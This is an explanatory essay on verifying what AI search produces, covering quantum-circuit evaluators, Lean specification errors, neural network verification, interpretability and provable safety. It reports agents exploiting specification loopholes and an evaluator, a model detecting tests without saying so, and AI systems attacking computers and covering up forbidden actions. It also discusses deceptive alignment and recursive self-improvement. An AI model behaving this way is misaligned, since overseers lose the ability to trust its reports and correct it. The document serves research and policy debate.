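Two papers from October 2026 describe how AI agents can improve quantum circuits using evaluators instead of Lean proofs. In *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations*, Khattar, Rubin and colleagues (2026) restrict resource-intensive parts of a program to circuits that an ordinary computer can check, then run those circuits on many random inputs. They say this works only under suitable assumptions about the inputs the circuit will receive. Five of these six researchers, all at Google, also worked on the November study with Lean.

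The arcsine problem has 16,777,217 possible inputs between −1 and 1. Ten thousand random tests would almost certainly reveal an error that affected one input in a thousand, but they have only about a 0.1% chance of including either −1 or 1, which the agents' circuit treats as special cases. An engineer who knows about these cases can test them deliberately, but a proof covers them even if nobody has thought of them.

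Random tests are much easier to set up than proofs, and they may be enough for a component that handles typical inputs and tolerates rare errors. The November study made most of its progress on arcsine using random tests.

In *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*, Crichigno and Flammia (2026) require every result to pass an exact verifier, so their method works only for problems whose solutions a computer can check exactly and quickly. An agent and a researcher build the verifier together. Before the search begins, the agent tests the verifier on a problem with a known answer, on published results and on deliberately broken solutions. The verifier is then frozen so that the search can't alter it.

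An exact verifier can be as conclusive as a proof for the circuit it checks, but people have to trust a new program written for one problem, whereas Lean users all rely on the same kernel. Testing the verifier with deliberately broken solutions is a good precaution, and writers of Lean specifications could test their specifications the same way, but this catches only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to try.

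### Search and proof for ordinary software

Researchers have combined search with proof for longer in ordinary software, but mostly for short routines, like those STOKE verified in 2012, or known algorithms, like those in the AlgoVeri benchmark, where LLMs write both the programs and the proofs. The eleven quantum programs that Ren and colleagues proved correct with LLM agents were also based on known methods. These results show that agents can write the proofs, but provide little evidence about whether they can discover better programs at the same time.

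One advantage of ordinary software over quantum programs is that people can run it. If a specification of sorting allows an empty list as the output, the first run of the program will reveal the problem. Writing a good specification still takes work. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite the proof of seL4, a small operating system core, which needed extensive revision before its formal specification matched what the system was meant to do.

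### Formal statements that miss their meaning

Mathematics offers the best evidence of how often formal statements go wrong, because many of them come with a version in ordinary language. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined 13 published versions of five problem collections that researchers use to test theorem-proving AI, with about 10,000 problems in total. Their automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the checks also produced a certificate that the statement was impossible to prove or true for trivial reasons. Many of these problems appear in several versions, so the 398 cases cover fewer separate problems. A person still needs to judge most of the other warnings.

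Some of the errors came from Lean's conventions. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 in the natural numbers, and 2 divided by 0 is 0. A statement can therefore look right to a mathematician but mean something else. Other statements left out a necessary condition. For example, the Lean version of one linear algebra problem omitted the condition that the spaces have finite dimension.

Contradictory conditions are more dangerous, because anything follows from them. One theorem assumed that a sequence had no period smaller than N, where a period is a distance after which the sequence repeats. But zero counts as a period of every sequence, since shifting by zero changes nothing. No sequence could meet the assumption, so the theorem was true whatever its conclusion.

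Errors of this kind can also mislead people about what has been solved. The AI system Aristotle settled Paul Erdős's problem 124 by proving a formal version that was weaker than the question Erdős had meant to ask. Nobody noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof, just as an unexpectedly easy success had drawn attention to the counting loophole in the quantum study.

LLMs are of limited help in finding such errors. On 92 problems with known faults, GPT-5.2 detected 91% of them, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for the theory of machine learning, reports three wrong statements that survived several rounds of review by an AI agent. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed ever more drastic changes to the proofs. A person eventually used counterexamples to show that the statements themselves were false. The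 project now recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and review it again if the proof attempts repeatedly fail.

Lean's acceptance of a proof does not establish that the written argument accompanying it is sound, even when the formal statement is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked a chatbot to turn a faulty argument into a Lean proof. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. This is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). The written argument used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. The chatbot corrected the mistake and returned a valid Lean proof.

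Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in a finite time. In one step, the written paper bounds a function and its derivatives using four additional derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean result uses five. In another, the two versions prove different bounds by different methods. They don't claim the written proof is wrong. Someone who needs only the main theorem can rely on Lean, but anyone who uses the four-derivative bound in other work is relying on a result that this part of the Lean proof doesn't establish.

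They also argue that removing ambiguity from mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem. No program can solve that problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Their result rules out a machine that faithfully translates every possible text. A person can still compare one specification with its intended meaning, just as people can prove a particular program correct despite Rice's theorem.

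The quantum study's wiki has the same division between proof and explanation. The verifier checks every program and partial proof before it goes in, so a team that copies a program can rely on its theorem. The notes on why an idea works or fails are reviewed summaries without formal proofs, and a team that uses an idea from them still has to prove it.

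## What readable and opaque products allow for control

People who use a product of search need to be able to control it as well as know that it is correct. Control means being able to inspect the product, guarantee that its behaviour stays within stated limits, change one part of it predictably, and withdraw it. The table compares the four kinds of product on these points.

| | Inspect | Bound | Change one part | Withdraw |
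|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People can follow the steps if the code is clear | A formal proof can cover every input | Edit a line, then repeat the tests or the proof | Restore the previous version |
| Construction | A computer can check the required property | The check settles whether it has the property | Change an entry, then check again | Go back to the previous best |
| Configuration | People can read the parts and settings | Limits on size, cost and the flow of information, but on little else | Change a setting, then train again to see the effect | Stop using it, though networks already trained with it remain |
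| Weights | People can print the numbers but only partly interpret them | Proofs of narrow properties, mostly for small networks | Train further, which may also change other behaviour | Restore the previous weights |

Readability matters most when someone wants to change one part of a product. An engineer who doubled the memory term in Google's scheduling formula could work out which machines would drop in the ranking. A neural network's weights rarely allow this kind of prediction. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a well-known neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Switching it off to stop the model recognising cars would probably also have made the model worse at recognising cats.

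Readability matters least when an operator withdraws a product. The operator can replace a file of weights as easily as a file of code, but cannot recall copies of either that other people have downloaded.

### Passing bounds through a network

A trained network is a long but fixed calculation, so people can prove things about it. For example, a tiny network might measure the gap between two sensor readings, p and q. One neuron calculates ReLU(p − q), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A second calculates ReLU(q − p), and the output is their sum. An engineer might want to prove that the output never exceeds 3 when p is between 2 and 5 and q is between 3 and 4.

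For the first neuron, p − q is smallest when p = 2 and q = 4, which gives −2, and largest when p = 5 and q = 3, which gives 2. After ReLU, the neuron's output is between 0 and 2. The same reasoning gives 0 to 2 for the second neuron. Adding the two ranges gives 0 to 4 for the network's output. This range is correct but too wide to prove the claim, because the method treats the neurons separately, although their outputs can never both be positive.

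Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If p is at least as large as q, the first neuron outputs p − q, which is at most 2, and the second outputs 0. If p is smaller, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs q − p, which is also at most 2. The output is at most 2 in both cases, so the claim holds for every possible pair of readings.

Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with n of them may need 2ⁿ. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues studied 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Their method splits a ReLU into cases only when necessary, and many ReLUs never need splitting. They proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so if it is close and on a collision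 course. In the worst case, the number of cases can still grow exponentially (*Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, 2021).

### Why exact verification is hard

Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds one when one exists.

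The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose the puzzle has conditions such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false", and the network's inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false. The example condition fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 in that case and 0 for every other combination of 0s and 1s. With one such neuron for each condition, the sum of their outputs is the number of conditions that fail.

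The inputs could also be fractions, which are not valid solutions. To exclude them, the network adds x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x. This term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The total output can then reach zero only if the puzzle has a solution, so proving that the output always stays above zero means proving that the puzzle has none. A method that quickly verified every ReLU network would also quickly solve every puzzle of this kind.

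This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out verifying a particular network or training networks that are easier to verify.

### What verification tools can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on networks with between about 100 and 138 million parameters (mostly weights). Each task gave the tools a network, a property and a time limit. The table gives some examples.

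| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters for chatbots | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the same label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is suitable in stated situations |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing every colour value by up to 1/255 of its range doesn't change the label |
| Wear on aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Estimated remaining life stays in a given range for given sensor readings |
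| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changing between one pixel and all of them slightly doesn't change the label |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 tasks in the main part of the competition, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It passes bounds through the network as formulas in the inputs, which preserves some of the relationships between neurons that plain ranges lose, and then splits cases where necessary. The original ACAS Xu proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished, while the competition allowed just under two minutes for each.

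The sizes in the table can make verification look more capable than it is. VGG-16 is large, but some of its tasks allowed changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers were deliberately made shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. Even a small LLM with 7 billion weights is about 90,000 times as large as these transformers.

The properties are also much narrower than what people want to know about an LLM. In the sentence-filter tasks, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that labels the list. One of these filters should recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a chatbot. If the question is phrased unusually and its numbers fall outside the box, the proof doesn't apply.

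Networks trained to be easy to verify are also less accurate. One image classifier in the competition labelled 83.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 66.0% of the images that the label was correct and would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2/255 of its range. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 labelled 57.2% of the images correctly, and the verifier could prove the same for 35.5% under these larger changes. Even random architectures from the DARTS search space averaged 97% accuracy after ordinary training, but without any guarantee.

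People also have to trust the verification tools. The organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 from Agate, an early prototype. They counted none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers describe as "vibe-coded", meaning written largely by prompting an LLM. One set of tasks uses logic puzzles with known answers, encoded much like the example above, to catch such mistakes.

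Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. When tools report that no counterexample exists, they don't yet have to supply a certificate that others can check, but Ladner and colleagues list this as a long-term goal. Rounding leaves another gap, because many tools analyze networks as if they used exact numbers, while real networks use rounded ones.

### Looking inside larger models

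For large models, the main alternative to proof is interpretability research, which studies a network's internal activity to learn how it produces its behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains a change of direction by the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The team used to aim for a full account of how a network works, by breaking it into understandable components and describing how they interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now prioritises work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

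Translating a model's internal activity into text has worked better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns a list of internal numbers into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the numbers.

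Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In some tests, the descriptions indicated that the model had detected that it was being tested, although its output didn't mention this. The method also helped LLM agents investigate a model that researchers had trained to misbehave.

However, accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that every statement in a description is true, and the training doesn't directly reward truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings by other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now uses tools of this kind as the basis for monitoring deployed models, but the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

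The need for such tools is growing because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Investigators also want to know what led Claude and other AI systems to attack real computer systems and try to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more optimistic and argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. In an early image model, almost none of the last-layer neurons made sense. Ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the share to 99 to 100%, with the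 same model size and training data.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Replying in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to their unpublished architectures. If Cammarata is right, editing weights should become more predictable. Bounding the network's behavior would still require a further step, because knowing what each neuron usually responds to doesn't establish what the whole network will do on every input.

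### The case for provable safety

Some researchers think people should not depend on opaque products at all when the stakes are high. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this case in *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a very capable AI might get past any barrier that people have only tested, but no AI can do what a correct proof rules out.

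One plan relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. An untrusted AI could write a program together with a proof that it meets people's requirements, and a simple, trusted checker would check the proof before the program could run. Neural networks would still do the learning, but tools would extract what the networks had learned and turn it into ordinary code that people can verify.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example. A network learned to add numbers, and an automatic tool analyzed it and produced a Python program for the same task. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. The proof covers the Python program, so people benefit from it only if they run that program instead of the network. Tegmark also argues that AGI without quantitative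 safety bounds should be illegal, much as selling drugs without them is.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a more general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier certifies that the AI meets the specification, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't, assuming the world model is right.

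For example, suppose a neural network controls a drug pump, and the specification allows at most 20 milligrams of the drug in the patient's body at any time. A simple limiter, separate from the network, never lets the pump deliver more than 2 milligrams per hour. According to the world model, the body removes the drug at a rate of at least 10% of the amount present per hour. At 20 milligrams, it removes at least 2 milligrams per hour, which is as much as the pump can add, so a patient who starts below 20 milligrams can never go above it.

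This guarantee holds whatever the network does, so people don't have to understand its weights. Similarly, the evolved scheduling rule in Google's data centres can only rank machines that other code has already found suitable. However, the pump's guarantee assumes that the body removes 10% of the drug per hour. In a patient with kidney disease whose body removes only 5%, the amount could rise to almost 40 milligrams even though the proof is correct.

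### Can people specify harm?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) mainly objects that the world model will usually be too inaccurate for a real guarantee. He points out that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not directly to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs would not make the lander's software fail, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

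Harm can also be very hard to define. A DNA sequence might be dangerous because it encodes a virus, or because someone could insert it into a human cell. Dickson argues that proving a new sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of simulated time for one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same objection about biology. It supports formally verified software, but not as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

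One commenter replied that Dickson attacks a broader proposal than its supporters made. The supporters had suggested DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and a list of known pathogens is much easier to specify than harm in general. But a machine that blocks every sequence on a list could still make a dangerous one that isn't on it. Dickson also describes supporters as promising a failure rate of zero, although in a passage he quotes, Dalrymple and colleagues ask only that the risk stay below a conservative limit.

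Omohundro replies that people don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He aims to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI, for example by proving that a device can't leak its cryptographic keys. Provably secure hardware could also limit an AI's computing power and its ability to copy itself, which would make a dangerous system easier to withdraw.

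Another commenter accepted that people can prove such properties of a single program, but asked how anyone could prove that the program won't harm other systems. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. To rule this out, the proof would need a description of every system the program might affect. A third commenter pointed out that an AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden location, and Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem.

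Later evidence supports both sides on different points. In 2024 Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and this has happened. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* now describes LLMs as making it feasible to formally verify software on a much larger scale. Writing the specification remains the harder part. In Google's quantum programming study, agents found loopholes in specifications that experts had written for a purely mathematical setting, and harm to people is much harder to specify than the number of gates in a circuit.

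Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits of specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not just practical. As part of the argument, Young proves that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. Like the result on ReLU networks, this doesn't rule out a proof about one carefully designed system.

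### Can people keep up with the code?

A second objection is that source code can be too long or strange for anyone to follow. Two specialists couldn't work out FunSearch's Weibull packing rule by reading it, though it is only a few lines long, and the mathematicians who tested AlphaEvolve found many of its search programs hard to interpret.

Supporters of provable safety can answer that people don't need to read the code if a machine checks a proof about it. Someone still has to review the specification, though, and that can also become long. Developers could also reward clarity during the search, but there is little evidence yet on how well this works.

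Even code that nobody fully understands has some advantages over weights. Engineers can search it for every place it deletes a file, run one part separately, or compare two versions line by line. Having the source code gives no assurance unless someone carries out these checks.

### Readable code around an opaque model

A readable program may also leave the important decisions to an opaque model. For instance, a ten-line program could ask an LLM whether each customer's complaint deserves a refund, and pay one whenever the output is yes. Reading the program would not show which complaints lead to refunds, because the LLM's weights determine that.

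The readable part can still set useful limits. If it blocks any refund above $100 and stops after 50 refunds a day, the company can't lose more than $5,000 a day in refunds, however badly the LLM behaves. This works because money is easy to count, but the program couldn't enforce a rule against misleading customers in the same way, since it would have to detect misleading answers.

The problem is greater when readable code helps train a model. AlphaEvolve's readable rule for dividing up matrix multiplications sped up Gemini's training, but engineers cannot learn from inspecting the rule how Gemini will behave once trained. A company could verify every program a search produced and still use those programs to build a more capable opaque model sooner.

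### What the bitter lesson implies

Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that general methods that exploit computation eventually beat systems built on human knowledge. The lesson is about how people obtain a product and doesn't imply that the product must be opaque. Search found AlphaDev's sorting routines, Lion's update rule and Google's scheduling formula, and people can read all three.

People who insist on designing every part of a system by hand will probably fall behind. The same may be true of people who accept only readable products in areas where nobody knows a short program for the task. The best systems for recognising photographs or writing text are all trained networks. Code is known to have replaced networks only on tasks with a compact solution, such as addition or the learning-rule penalty that Lu and colleagues reduced to a formula in two variables. *Formal Verification is Overrated*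 raises the related objection that building only verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

This argument is about competition, and it would be weaker if laws or agreements applied the same requirements to everyone. It also does not establish how much readable code can do. Ten years ago, automatic search could not have found many of the evolved programs in use today, so the range of tasks with readable solutions may keep growing.

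### Searches that select goals

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, raises the concern that a search could select a product that itself pursues a goal. The paper calls the outer search, such as gradient descent, the base optimiser. It calls the resulting network a mesa-optimiser if the network works by considering possible actions and choosing those that best serve some objective.

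The two objectives need not be the same, because the outer search scores only what the network does. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many surviving children, but people pursue other goals, such as comfort, and use contraception. Similarly, a network could do well throughout training by pursuing a goal that coincides with the intended one there, and then behave differently in new situations.

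The most worrying case is what the paper calls deceptive alignment. A network with a different goal might recognise when people are training or testing it and behave well then so that they don't change it. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference. Hubinger and colleagues expect learned optimisation to be more likely when tasks are varied, since a network can't store a response to every situation.

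Good evidence supports parts of this argument. Searches can produce optimisers, since many of AlphaEvolve's products were programs that themselves searched for mathematical objects. People wrote the score those programs optimised, so the objective was not hidden. Products can also behave differently when tested. For example, one GPU kernel exploited its evaluator, but reviewers could see the exploit in the code, and it involved no goal.

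The evidence about goals inside weights is less direct. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 indicates that a model can detect that it is being tested without saying so, which is one condition for deceptive alignment. The attempts to cover up forbidden actions that Lindsey mentions would be expected from a model with its own goal, but a model could also have learned to make them because training rewarded it for passing checks. None of this establishes that training has produced a model with a lasting hidden goal that it protects.

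This risk depends greatly on the kind of product. A 17-instruction sorting routine can't contain a hidden plan, and a person can confirm this by reading it. Nobody can rule out a hidden goal by reading a large set of weights, and tests would miss a goal that affects behaviour only outside testing.

### Limits on the search process

Because people can't yet fully inspect or bound the most capable products, some proposals restrict how companies produce them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed legislation that includes a limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models.

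Amodei describes this as a spectrum. At one end are routine uses, such as making chips calculate more efficiently, as AlphaEvolve did for Gemini. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, without people intervening or understanding what was happening. He thinks models can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that allowing it would be dangerous.

The proposed limit would bar a company that develops a much more capable model from using it to improve future leading models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A government agency could extend this waiting period substantially. People could use the time to test the model before its work affected the next one. The rule doesn't depend on anyone being able to read the model's weights or the code it writes.

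Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day waiting period. It has also delayed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment, according to a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the idea but says the period is too short. The table gives the group's median estimates of how long each measure would delay two milestones.

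| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates for the longer period assume that the period starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. They come from a model of future AI progress that nobody can yet test, and Lifland describes them as highly uncertain. The group estimates the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues during the delay. It suspects this estimate is slightly too low.

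Amodei's rule applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so someone has to decide what counts as significant. A company that released many slightly better models could avoid the rule unless the agency added up the improvements. Companies could also keep using their older models for research throughout the waiting period.

Lifland and his colleagues would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. They also want a pause as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement, because they expect making very advanced AI safe to take many years. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that companies can make the risks very small with the right choices.

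The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this last claim without arguing for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also criticises Anthropic's strategy of staying at the front of the field to set an example on safety. Other companies may copy Anthropic's safety practices, which Mowshowitz considers inadequate, but Anthropic's progress pushes them to develop more capable models faster.
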